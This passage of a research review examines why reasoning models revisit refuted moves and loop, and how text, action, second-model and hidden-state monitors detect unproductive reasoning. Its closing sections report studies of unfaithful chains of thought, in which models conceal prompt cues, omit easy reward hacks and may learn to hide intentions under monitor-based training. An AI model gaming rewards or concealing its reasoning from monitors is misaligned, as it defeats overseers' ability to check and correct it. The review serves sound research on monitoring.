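These rules are indirect evidence, though. Sonnet 5 wrote the chess rules from pairs of traces, and was told to find up to three lessons in each pair and phrase them in general terms. A few striking cases could have produced a rule. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the student returned to refuted moves before or after it had the document.

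With the document, the student solved 39.0% of puzzles, up from 24.8% and close to the teacher's 41.0%. The document also covers when to use tools and when to stop checking, and nobody tested it without the rule about dead moves, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that rule.

*What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post by lmccall on OpenAI's community forum, contains a more extreme example. lmccall asked a small OpenAI model, "5.4-mini", to recommend a program that maps the dependencies in a codebase. The response names a tool called Repotoire, marks it "already used, so move on", and names it again on the next line. Later labels include "still duplicate", "stop looping" and "broken loop again". More than 30 lines begin with "Repotoire". At one point the response describes another tool, Depwire, normally, but it returns to Repotoire under the next heading.

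This is one user's anecdote, and the repetition is in the visible answer, not in a chain of thought. Still, the model repeatedly and correctly labelled the option as used, then included it again in the next line.

### How often models go back

In 2025, Marjanović and colleagues tried to measure rumination in DeepSeek-R1. They divided its traces into a statement of the problem, a first full attempt, a series of cycles in which the model reconsiders that attempt, and a final decision. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces this way, and the researchers inspected its labels. The first attempt was usually longer than any later cycle. In the later cycles that were long, the model typically tried a new approach and followed it through. In the short ones, it mostly revisited an approach it had already considered or dropped a new one before finishing it.

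In one of these traces, the model answers a grade-school question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white. After reaching the correct total of 3, it checks the phrase "half that much" three times and interprets it the same way each time.

For a numerical rate, they counted the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once in a trace. They also measured the variety of its words:

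$$H = \frac{-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the trace and *p*(*w*) is the fraction of those words that are *w*. A trace that never reused a word would score 1. Repetition rose and variety fell as mathematics problems became harder.

Length could account for some of this. Longer texts reuse more of their phrases, and log *N* keeps growing after a text has used up most of its vocabulary. If harder problems produce longer traces, both numbers will move in the observed direction anyway. However, across the four kinds of task studied, more time spent reconsidering didn't necessarily mean more rumination. Counting repeated phrases also can't distinguish returning to a rejected approach from returning to an accepted one, and it misses returns expressed in new words.

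*When Does In-Context Search Help?* counts failed AIME traces that keep resuming from a ruled-out point, which is closer to the chess case. In all three distilled Qwen models, the share of such traces was lower with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, than with greedy decoding.

| Model size | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
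| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

The table has no figures for successful traces, so it doesn't show whether returning to a rejected move contributes to failure. Both columns cover the same models, so the difference between them comes from how each token is picked. A good part of the returning under greedy decoding therefore comes from always taking the most probable token, and a considered decision to look again is a poor explanation for that part.

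*ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of the reasoning through long traces, distinguishes abandoned branches from dead ones. An abandoned branch is unfinished, but nothing has refuted it. The model later returns to it in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task. The model usually still reaches the answer, either on that branch or by another path.

Models also return to branches they have already rejected. In the large majority of these cases, the branch really was a dead end and the model returned without "re-opening" it, which presumably means without first withdrawing the rejection. This behaviour was associated with traces that were cut off before they finished. Repetition in general harmed answers less than the other failures in the study, and it added few tokens beyond the repeated steps.

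### A verdict that is only text

A program that searches a game tree can avoid useless returns by storing the result for each position it examines and checking those results before examining a position again. If it has already refuted a move, it prunes the branch, skipping the move and everything that could follow. The lookup is part of the program, so a stored result takes effect every time.

A language model working through a chain of thought has no such table. If it writes "Knight takes e5 loses the queen," that sentence is a few tokens among thousands, and it influences later steps only if the model's computation gives it enough weight. The model can still write "Let me try knight takes e5" a page later.

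*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) turns this contrast into a definition. It describes a problem as a set of states, the permitted steps between them, a starting state and one or more goals. A dead end is a non-goal state from which no step leads directly to a new state. An exploration is systematic if it takes only permitted steps, reaches a goal and contains no unnecessary states. A state is unnecessary if some stretch containing it could be cut without breaking the chain of permitted steps or losing a goal or a dead end. An exploration that returns to a state it has already explored usually contains unnecessary states, so it isn't systematic.

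Their examples include the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, and tried the same sum in a different order. It still found the solution, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B repeated the same two attempts 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues suggest that models return to rejected moves because they have no record of visited states and detect repetition mainly in recent text. They didn't test these potential causes, but a related observation fits. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tried many combinations in the 24 Game, the researchers asked it to summarise all its attempts, and it listed only a small part of them. The model may have shortened the list, but if it can't recover its earlier attempts even when asked, it probably doesn't consult them before each new one.

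They also calculate how a solver that wanders will do on larger problems. Suppose a solution lies at the end of *d* two-way choices, *m* of the possible endings are solutions, and the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability *q* each time. They give its chance of success as

$$1-(1-q^{\,d-1})^m$$

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, this is 99% for 10 choices but only 38% for 30. A model can therefore look competent on small problems and fail abruptly on larger ones. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the routes to the ten solutions as independent, although they would share some early branches.

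However, this calculation is about branches the solver skips. Returning to a branch loses a solution only if the solver runs out of tokens. Lu and colleagues' main measurement is also about skipping. They had six models list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements, and the models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew. They give examples of returns but don't report how often returns occur.

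The Repotoire response and the sum that makes 19 are the best evidence that a model can reach a verdict and then not use it. In both cases, the model wrote the right verdict and returned to the option anyway. Neither case leaves much room for doubt, since the name is on the page and the arithmetic is easy.

### Doubt, and what a second check is worth

In chess, by contrast, a model can easily misjudge a move. A model that treated its own refutations as fallible would have a reason to reconsider a rejected move, and a short calculation shows how strong that reason is.

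Suppose that 30% of the moves a model considers are good, and that its checks are 80% reliable, whether the move is good or bad. After one verdict of "bad", the chance that the move is good after all is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = 0.097$$

or 9.7%. That may be worth a second look if the alternatives are poor. How much a second "bad" adds depends on whether the second check can go wrong independently of the first.

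| Second check | Chance that the move is good after two "bad" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 2.6% |
| Copies the first verdict half the time, otherwise independent | 6.7% |
| Always repeats the first verdict, errors included | 9.7% |

In the last row, the second check used tokens without changing anything, and a tenth check wouldn't change anything either. The number of times a trace returns to a move is therefore a poor measure of how well the model has tested that move.

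Repeated checks can also do harm. After one "bad" verdict, an independent second check has about a 26% chance of coming out "good". That only cancels the first verdict and returns the move to its original 30% chance of being good, so it is still probably bad. A model that keeps checking until it gets a favourable result, and then plays the move, has a 67% chance of accepting a bad move within five independent checks. Harmful overthinking could arise this way even though each check is fairly reliable.

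The reliability of chess checks seems to vary widely between models. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models played full games against each other without a list of legal moves. A model that submitted an illegal or badly formatted move had up to three more attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, the teacher in the D-Skill experiment above, consistently needed more than five of these retries per game, and often more than ten, while the best-performing Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2.

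A frequent mistake was to leave the king in check. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, where memorised openings probably help. When a model loses track of the pieces, there is good reason to doubt its refutations. Qwen3.6's task was easier in the D-Skill puzzles because it received a list of legal moves, but it still had to work out the board several moves ahead without tools.

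The exceptions in the D-Skill document fit the calculation well. The document rules out rereading old analysis because the student is likely to misread the board in the same way again. It allows checks with a tool, which works out the position exactly and doesn't depend on the student's reading. Another rule lets the student stop verifying once it has confirmed the facts behind a winning idea. But if the first check relied on the student's own reading of the compressed text notation for the position, the student must compare that reading with the printed board before stopping.

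The tools are not fully independent either. Some play out only the replies that the student enters, so if it has overlooked the opponent's best reply, running the same line again won't reveal it. Another lists every check and capture the opponent has after a move, but not the quiet moves. Pipis and colleagues give a mathematical example of this problem, in which a model working on an AIME question set up the same faulty equation again and again.

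Doubt doesn't explain much of why models return to rejected moves, though it would be a reasonable motive. A model that doubts a refutation should examine the step it doubts. *ARBOR* found that models usually re-enter dead branches without reconsidering why they rejected them, and Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often re-examines conclusions right after expressing confidence in them. They contrast this with human reasoners, who monitor their confidence as they work and use it to decide whether to change course. A model could still be uncertain without expressing it, and its hidden states might contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the text.

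### Choices that ignore the deeper analysis

A model might also return to a refuted move, or play it, because the refutation never counted for much in its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested how much written analysis influences moves in a simple board game. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied the sum 2 plus 3.)

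The game is four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players may take any empty square. The researchers chose it because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. They ran a tournament of 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, which gave 9,696 traces. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree of the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. When a person did the same for 140 traces, the person's tree was identical to GPT-5's in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move.

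They then looked for the rule that best predicts a model's choice from its tree. Each rule starts from a score *h* for a board as it stands, based on features such as how many pieces each side has in a row. Where the trace looks further ahead, the value of a board is

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\,V_{\text{next}}$$

*V*next is the value of the best continuation for whoever moves next, and *γ* sets how much weight it gets. At *γ* = 1, the rule uses only the position at the end of each analysed line, as a standard game-playing program does. At *γ* = 0, it uses only the board right after the model's own move and ignores the continuations in the trace.

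Suppose move A leads to a promising board with a score of 5, but the trace contains a reply that lowers the score to −4. Move B scores only 2, and the trace contains no reply that lowers it. With *γ* = 1, A is worth −4 and B is worth 2, so B is chosen. With *γ* = 0.1, A is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.1 and B is still worth 2, so A is chosen even though the trace contains its refutation.

For all 13 models with enough data, the best-fitting *γ* was close to zero. The shallow rule predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. By contrast, earlier research found that the full-tree approach better predicted the moves of people playing the same game.

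The result depends partly on the scoring function, which might misjudge boards deeper in the tree. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of features. With those features, *γ* was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may give deeper analysis some weight. The shallow rule can still account for some threats, because a board where the opponent already has three in a row scores badly without any further search.

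Predicting a choice well doesn't show what causes it, so the researchers also edited the traces of three models. They cut selected paragraphs, made the model answer immediately from what was left, and recorded how often it changed its move.

| What they left out of the trace | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of another move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
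| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| As in the row above, but with paragraphs about only the model's own move put back | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs about only the opponent's replies also put back | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The written analysis matters, since removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in nearly a third of cases or more. But the paragraphs about the move itself were enough to restore nearly all the original choices, and the opponent's replies added almost nothing.

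In 40% to 68% of cases, the model picked the same move even with all the analysis of that move removed. It may not have needed that analysis, because some positions probably had one obvious move and the opening scan of the board for threats was still there.

However, this test can't rule out an indirect effect of the deeper analysis. A paragraph about only the model's own move can contain a conclusion such as "this square looks strong", which the model may have reached by considering the replies. Putting that paragraph back would then also put back the result of the deeper analysis. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't need the deeper paragraphs in front of it when it chooses, but they may still have affected what it wrote after them. The prediction results are some evidence against this, because the models' choices should have followed the deeper analysis more closely if conclusions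 carried it forward.

If these findings hold for chess, they would explain both habits that the D-Skill rules are meant to stop. A refutation is usually a reply by the opponent, so it is in the part of the analysis that has little influence on the choice. The move would look as attractive after the refutation as before, and the model might go back to it or play it. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues didn't study Qwen3.6 and couldn't count returns, since their search trees merge repeated mentions of a move.

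They offer several reasons why models might ignore their deeper analysis. One is that the further ahead a model imagines the board, the more likely it is to have a piece in the wrong place, so giving those boards little weight may be a sensible policy that it learned in training. On this account, the model doubts all distant analysis, whether or not it is correct, rather than one particular refutation.

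In the same study, models that considered more candidate moves won more games. Once the researchers had accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. With only 14 models the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that considering a new move is usually a better use of tokens than revisiting one already considered.

### When going back makes sense

People return to rejected moves too. For a study published in the 1940s and later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players, including grandmasters, think aloud while they chose a move. They often returned to a move they had already examined, sometimes several times, and analysed it further each time. De Groot called this progressive deepening.

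A well-known opening trap, Légal's mate, shows why that can pay off. White's knight is shielding the queen from an enemy bishop, and White is considering using the knight to take a pawn on e5. In this invented trace, the return overturns the first verdict:

> Knight takes e5 loses the queen, because the bishop takes it on d1. Castling is safe but slow. I'll go back to knight takes e5. After the bishop takes the queen, my bishop takes on f7 with check, the king has to go to e7, and my other knight goes to d5, which is checkmate.

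Black can take the queen, so the refutation was correct up to that point, but it ended two moves too early. A rule against reconsidering a rejected move would have made the model miss the win.

Chess programs also return to moves they have already searched. Most search all the moves to a small depth, then start again and search one step deeper, repeating this until time runs out. They store each result with the depth of the search that produced it, and use that depth to determine whether to reuse the result or search further. A sentence in a chain of thought, however, rarely records how thoroughly the model checked something.

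A rejected move can also turn out to be the best one available because the alternatives are worse, even if the analysis of the move itself hasn't changed. For example, a player might reject a move that loses a pawn, then find that every other move loses a rook. The D-Skill students had less need to worry about this because they were told that each puzzle has one clearly best move. In an ordinary game, a player in a lost position might have nothing to play if refuted moves were banned.

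Under Lu and colleagues' definition, whether a return is unnecessary depends on what counts as a state. If a state is just "knight takes e5", the return in the trace above is unnecessary. If it also includes how far the model has analysed the move, the return reaches a new state and is part of a systematic search. Researchers therefore have to define a state before they count returns.

Returning to a rejected move is part of a search if the second visit adds a longer line of play, a new tool result, or a comparison with an alternative that has since failed, even if the search finds nothing. If the second visit only restates the first, the text can't show whether the model was in doubt or had failed to use its verdict. Playing the refuted move without giving a new reason is stronger evidence of that failure, because the refutation evidently didn't decide the choice.

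Experiments could separate the explanations better than reading traces can. Researchers could take a trace that has just refuted a move, delete the refutation, and sample many continuations of both versions. If the model returns to the move equally often in both, it isn't using the refutation. They could also replace the model's own refutation with one labelled as the output of a reliable program. The model should then return to the move less often if it had been returning out of doubt, and about as often as before if it ignores refutations. None of the studies discussed here ran either test on rejected moves, although Chen and colleagues' editing method would need only small changes to do so.

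## Can a monitor tell that the thinking has stopped helping?

A monitor has to judge a chain of thought while the model is still writing it. A simple program can detect a loop once the text has started to repeat, but predicting one is much harder. One predictor caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, but it also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Unnecessary reasoning that never repeats is even harder to detect from the text. On easy questions, a model's hidden states often indicate its final answer long before the text does, but only someone who runs the model can read them.

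### Counting repeated text

The simplest monitor uses only the text as the model generates it. One common design splits the text into pieces of fixed length, computes a short fingerprint of each piece, and stores the positions where each fingerprint occurred. If the same piece keeps recurring within a short distance, the monitor flags a possible loop. This method takes almost no compute and needs no training.

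The alarm comes later when the repeated passage is longer. Pipis and colleagues flagged a loop when some run of 30 tokens appeared 20 times. A model that repeats a 30-token sentence triggers that rule after 600 tokens, but one that repeats a 200-token paragraph takes about 3,800. Even that delay is tolerable if the model would otherwise run to a limit of 30,000 tokens. A looser rule would react sooner, but it would also flag solutions that keep reusing an algebraic expression, as the looser rule they tried did.

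Repetition counters miss semantic loops and can raise false alarms on text that has to repeat, such as the zeros in a long decimal or the rows of a table.

A program can catch slightly reworded repeats with an embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split traces at every blank line and marked a paragraph as repetitive if its similarity to some earlier paragraph was at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, more than 55% of the tokens that three small distilled models wrote on GPQA-Diamond at temperature zero were repetition. Such a high threshold probably misses most real paraphrases, so the true share may be larger.

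They consider this method too slow to use while a model is writing. Every paragraph has to go through the embedding model, and comparing each one with all the earlier ones takes about 20,000 comparisons for a trace of 200 paragraphs. This seems a little pessimistic, because a live monitor could look back only 100 paragraphs, as they did when they labelled traces to train their own detector.

A developer could penalise repetition instead of using a monitor, but a penalty applies throughout the trace, while a monitor doesn't interfere until it raises an alarm. Xie and colleagues tried three repetition penalties on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The presence penalty did little harm, but a frequency penalty, which grows each time a token recurs, cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%.

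### Watching what an agent does

For an agent, a monitor can compare actions instead of sentences. It needs the record of tool calls and results, which whoever runs the agent already has, so it works even when the model's reasoning is hidden. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns, including these:

| Pattern | Alarm after |
|---|---|
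| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or real progress | 3 in a row |
| Two actions alternate, each with its usual result | 6 cycles |

The agent in the Nvidia forum thread called one tool with the same parameters dozens of times. It would have triggered the first rule on its fourth call if the results were also the same.

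The hard part is deciding when two actions are the same. By default, the detector from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, treats two tool calls as the same only if all their inputs match. It therefore misses an agent that searches for "train arrival time", then "arrival time of train", then "when does the train arrive". Developers can change what counts as a match, but if they compare only tool names, the detector flags reading ten different files as a loop.

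Some repetition is harmless. An agent waiting for a program to finish may have to check its status many times, and "still running" is the right result each time. OpenRouter lets developers exempt status-checking tools, so the detector records the repeated calls without blocking them.

These detectors don't measure how much an agent thinks between actions. An agent with analysis paralysis, which plans at length but does little, may never repeat a call. If it writes 30,000 tokens of plans before its next action, a rule that counts messages records only one.

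### Asking a second model

A second language model can read the chain of thought and judge whether it is still making progress. It needs the raw text, but in principle it can recognise semantic loops and rumination that a counter can't. Developers can describe in ordinary English what it should look for.

But the second model may not be reliable. In *Speculative Probing*, GPT-5.4-mini matched GPT-5.4's loop labels only about as often as expected by chance. Even a good judge can't always tell a useful check from a redundant one.

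The cost also rises quickly with the length of the trace. Suppose the monitor rereads a 20,000-token trace from the start after every 1,000 tokens. It reads 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second, and so on, for a total of 210,000. Xie and colleagues quote a 2025 price list on which output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens. Even at that ratio, the monitoring would cost more than twice as much as the trace if both models had the same prices.

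A smaller monitor or a provider that stores the text it has already processed would reduce this. Reading only the latest 2,000 tokens each time would also reduce it, but then the monitor couldn't detect that the model had rejected the same option 10,000 tokens earlier.

### Reading repetition from inside the model

Whoever runs a model can also monitor its internal signals. The easiest signals to use are the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. In examples that Duan and colleagues plotted for two models, the uncertainty in those probabilities dropped almost to zero when the text began to repeat, but kept fluctuating in normal traces. A program could check for a long stretch of near-certainty, though copying a formula or a list might also produce one.

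Xie and colleagues' detector takes the hidden state from the model's last layer at each blank line and passes it to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the detector raises an alarm. The model has to compute the hidden state anyway, so the detector adds very little computation.

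To train the classifier, they collected 1,000 traces from each model and marked repetitive paragraphs with the embedding method. They then found the first run of several such paragraphs and labelled every paragraph from there on as repetitive, including any that weren't. They reasoned that a model rarely gets out of such a loop, so any point after it starts is a good place to stop.

For the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the classifier classified 90% to 94% of paragraphs correctly at temperature zero and 78% to 94% at temperature 0.6. The lowest figure was on AIME 2025, where incorrect training labels may be part of the problem. On that benchmark, 82% of the paragraphs after the supposed point of no return were repetitive at temperature zero, but only 14% were at temperature 0.6. With sampling, the model usually went back to writing new material, so a rule that labels every paragraph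 after that point as repetitive is wrong about most of them.

Accuracy per paragraph is also a poor guide to how often the monitor would interrupt a good trace. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of normal paragraphs, independently. The chance that it flags both paragraphs in a given adjacent pair is only 0.25%, but a trace of 200 paragraphs has 199 such pairs, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 38%. Real errors probably cluster, which would change the figure, but a monitor will always have more chances to be wrong on a longer trace.

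Xie and colleagues describe the models as "self-aware" when they are trapped in a loop, which goes further than the evidence. The classifier shows only that hidden states differ between repetitive and normal text, which is unsurprising because the model has the repeated text in its input. The model keeps repeating itself, which suggests that it mostly doesn't use this difference.

A classifier like this needs open weights or the developer's cooperation, and each model needs its own classifier. Xie and colleagues warn that performance may vary between combinations of model and task.

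### Predicting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops before any sentence repeats. The ideas in a trace often start to repeat before the wording does, and the team found that the hidden states start to resemble those of a loop at about the time when the ideas start to repeat. Their predictor covers only statement loops, because long calculations often have to repeat digits.

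It starts with a linear probe trained to separate looping text from ordinary reasoning. For each new sentence, the program averages the last-layer hidden states of its tokens into one vector *h* and computes a score

$$x = w \cdot h + b$$

in which training has set the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A positive score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop than like ordinary reasoning. One high score isn't much evidence, so the program keeps a running sum:

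$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The monitor keeps a running sum that rises when a sentence scores above the reference value *r*, the average score in normal traces, and falls when a sentence scores below it. The sum never drops below zero, so a long run of low scores can't offset the high scores of a later loop. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum has stayed above a threshold for a set number of sentences. Statisticians call this the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, and use it to detect a change in any stream of measurements.

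Here is an invented example, with *r* = 0.2, a threshold of 1.5, and an alarm after two sentences above it:

| Sentence | Score *x* | *x* − *r* | Running sum *S* | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | yes, alarm |

The second condition protects against false alarms from single odd sentences. If one sentence scored 1.8 and the next scored 0, the sum would rise to 1.6 and then fall to 1.4, so the count would restart without an alarm.

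Duan and colleagues tested eight open models on LoopBench with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. The sum had to stay above the threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model, and a loop counted as caught only if the alarm came before the repetition began. The predictor caught 64% to 76% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. For the loops it caught, the warning came on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead, or roughly 37 to 51 sentences. When they dropped the requirement to stay above the threshold, detection rose to between 72% and 86%, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

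The false alarm rate is surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold, though they call it low. They collected 50 normal traces for each model, took the highest sum among them, and multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.5 to get the threshold. If the normal traces in the test were of the same kind, no more than about 1 in 51 should have exceeded even the highest sum before it was multiplied.

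The choice of *r* may explain part of the gap. Because *r* equals the average normal score, the sum has no steady downward drift during normal reasoning, and chance fluctuations build up. Their typical size grows with the square root of the number of sentences, so a trace four times as long tends to reach a sum about twice as high. If the normal test traces were longer than the calibration traces, many could have crossed the threshold by chance. Setting *r* between the typical normal and looping scores would prevent this, but warnings would come later.

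### How many alarms would be right?

Half of the traces in a balanced test set are loops. In ordinary use loops are much rarer, and that changes what an alarm means. If a share *π* of traces loop, and the monitor catches a share *D* of those and wrongly flags a share *F* of the others, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The predictor's results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen were *D* = 74% and *F* = 24%. With those rates, 10,000 traces would give:

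| Share of traces that loop | Loops caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,700 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 10% | 740 | 2,160 | 26% |
| 1% | 74 | 2,376 | 3% |

At a loop rate of 1%, 97 out of 100 alarms would be false. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 24% to about 0.75% for half of the alarms to be correct.

Rates this low are realistic. Duan and colleagues also tested their models at a temperature of 0.6 on 200 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines at graduate level. The same distilled model had statement loops on 6.0% of the questions, and Qwen3-8B had them on 1.5%. If the predictor worked as well there as on LoopBench, about 16% of its alarms would be correct for the distilled model and 3% for Qwen3-8B. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B had no statement loops, so any alarm would be false.

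Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Ending the trace would be a bad response, since it would cut off about a quarter of the normal traces. But an alarm could instead prompt a second model to read the trace more closely. That model would read only the flagged quarter of the traces, which would take much less compute than reading them all.

The predictor also has to save more tokens than the simple counter. Suppose a model starts repeating a 30-token sentence at token 10,000, and the limit is 30,000. The counter stops it at about 10,600 and saves 19,400 tokens. The predictor would stop it at about 8,300 and save roughly 2,300 more. Across the 74 loops caught in the bottom row of the table, the predictor would save about 170,000 extra tokens, or about 70 for each false alarm. If handling a false alarm uses more than that, the counter alone saves more.

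Besides saving tokens, a warning could help rescue the answer. The experiment in which QwQ-32B continued its student's traces suggested that an intervention is more likely to do this before the final loop begins, and rescuing the answer to a hard problem can be worth far more than 2,300 tokens.

### When the model has settled before its text does

A monitor that looks for loops will miss a trace that keeps producing new sentences after the model has in effect chosen its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. It used multiple-choice questions with four options and compared three ways to predict, partway through a trace, which option the model would finally choose.

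One monitor was an attention probe on the hidden states. It learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines them. It replaced a linear probe on a single token, which did hardly better than chance, probably because information about the answer is concentrated at certain tokens and a single-token probe usually misses them. The attention probe was trained on traces cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage.

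Another was a forced answer, with the probability of each option recorded. The last was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to the same point and reported which option the reasoning model had committed to, or "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

They ran these tests on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, where the questions need several steps of reasoning, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

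Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster accuracy rose over the trace for the text monitor than for each of the other two methods. A difference near zero means that the text and the internal signal improve together, while a large one means that the text only later reveals information that was already present internally.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe against text monitor | Forced answer against text monitor |
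|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. DeepSeek-R1's traces closely fit the paper's contrast between easy and hard questions. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120B, where the gap on the hard questions was still about half as large as on the easy ones.

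In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces (41%), the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that.

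Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with its distilled Qwen versions on MMLU-Redux and found that the probe generally predicted the final answer earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Small models presumably have to work out some answers that larger ones can recall.

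### Is a confident model only pretending to think?

The word "performative" suggests that the extra reasoning is for show, which the experiments don't establish. The text monitor was instructed to report an answer only if the text indicated one. There is no text at the start of a trace, so the monitor would trail the probe there even if the trace accurately reflected the model's reasoning. The probe's early lead shows that the model could have answered without reasoning, but this is also true of an ordinary model that has learned the fact.

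A confident model may also have good reason to check. In another of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 is asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line is written for Python 2, and the model at first favours the answer that would be right in that version. The probe's confidence in that answer climbs to 90%. At step 38 the model considers the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another option. A monitor that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have left it with the wrong answer.

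Boppana and colleagues also tested whether phrases of doubt reflect real uncertainty. They had Gemini mark each step where the model backtracked, reconsidered, or reported a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. They conclude that these moments mostly do reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence. A rate a little over twice as high is evidence for a link, but a much weaker one than "almost exclusively" implies.

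The timing was less clear. After the probe's leading probability shifted by 20%, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within the next ten steps on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120B, phrases such as "Wait" tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed considerably with the window size. So a monitor can't rely on "Wait" as a sign that the model's answer is changing at that moment.

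The probe also has a limit, because it predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. A confident prediction can indicate that more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, but a model that is confidently wrong might be the one that would benefit most from further reasoning.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A performative trace is unfaithful because it leaves out how confident the model already is, even if it contains no false statements. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the usual reward for right answers explains this, because it favours text that is on topic and mostly true but doesn't encourage the model to state a conclusion when it reaches one.

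The survey by Hu and colleagues describes more serious gaps. In some of the studies it covers, a cue in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the chain of thought didn't mention the cue. In others, the final answer contradicted the reasoning before it. Models trained on synthetic tasks could produce correct answers after invalid reasoning, and training them on corrupted traces did little harm. The survey finds reasoning models more faithful than the models they were built from, but still far from perfectly faithful. It concludes that hidden states may be a more reliable signal than the text, and cites work in which models encoded whether their answer was correct but didn't use that information to stop checking.

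A monitor can detect a verbatim loop from the text alone, without knowing anything about the model's internal state. The text is a less reliable guide to whether the model still needs to think, because that depends on the internal state, which the text may not reflect accurately.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's chain of thought what the model is doing or is about to do. Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, suggests that monitorability depends on the task. Hu and colleagues report that models often reveal a hack in their reasoning when it takes several steps to work out, but often don't mention it when it's easy. Similarly, in *Reasoning Theater*, the chain of thought was most informative on questions the model couldn't answer without it.

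However, training a model on a monitor's verdicts is risky. Hu and colleagues report that penalising visible signs of reward hacking can reduce it, but that too much of this training may teach a model to hide its intentions. Something similar could happen with overthinking if developers penalised every "Wait". The model might keep hesitating but use different words, and the monitor would then report an improvement that hadn't occurred.

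### Who can see the reasoning?

Anyone with enough computing power can run all of these monitors on an open model. Outsiders can run fewer of them on commercial models, because customers have no access to the hidden states and several developers, including OpenAI, show only summaries of the reasoning.

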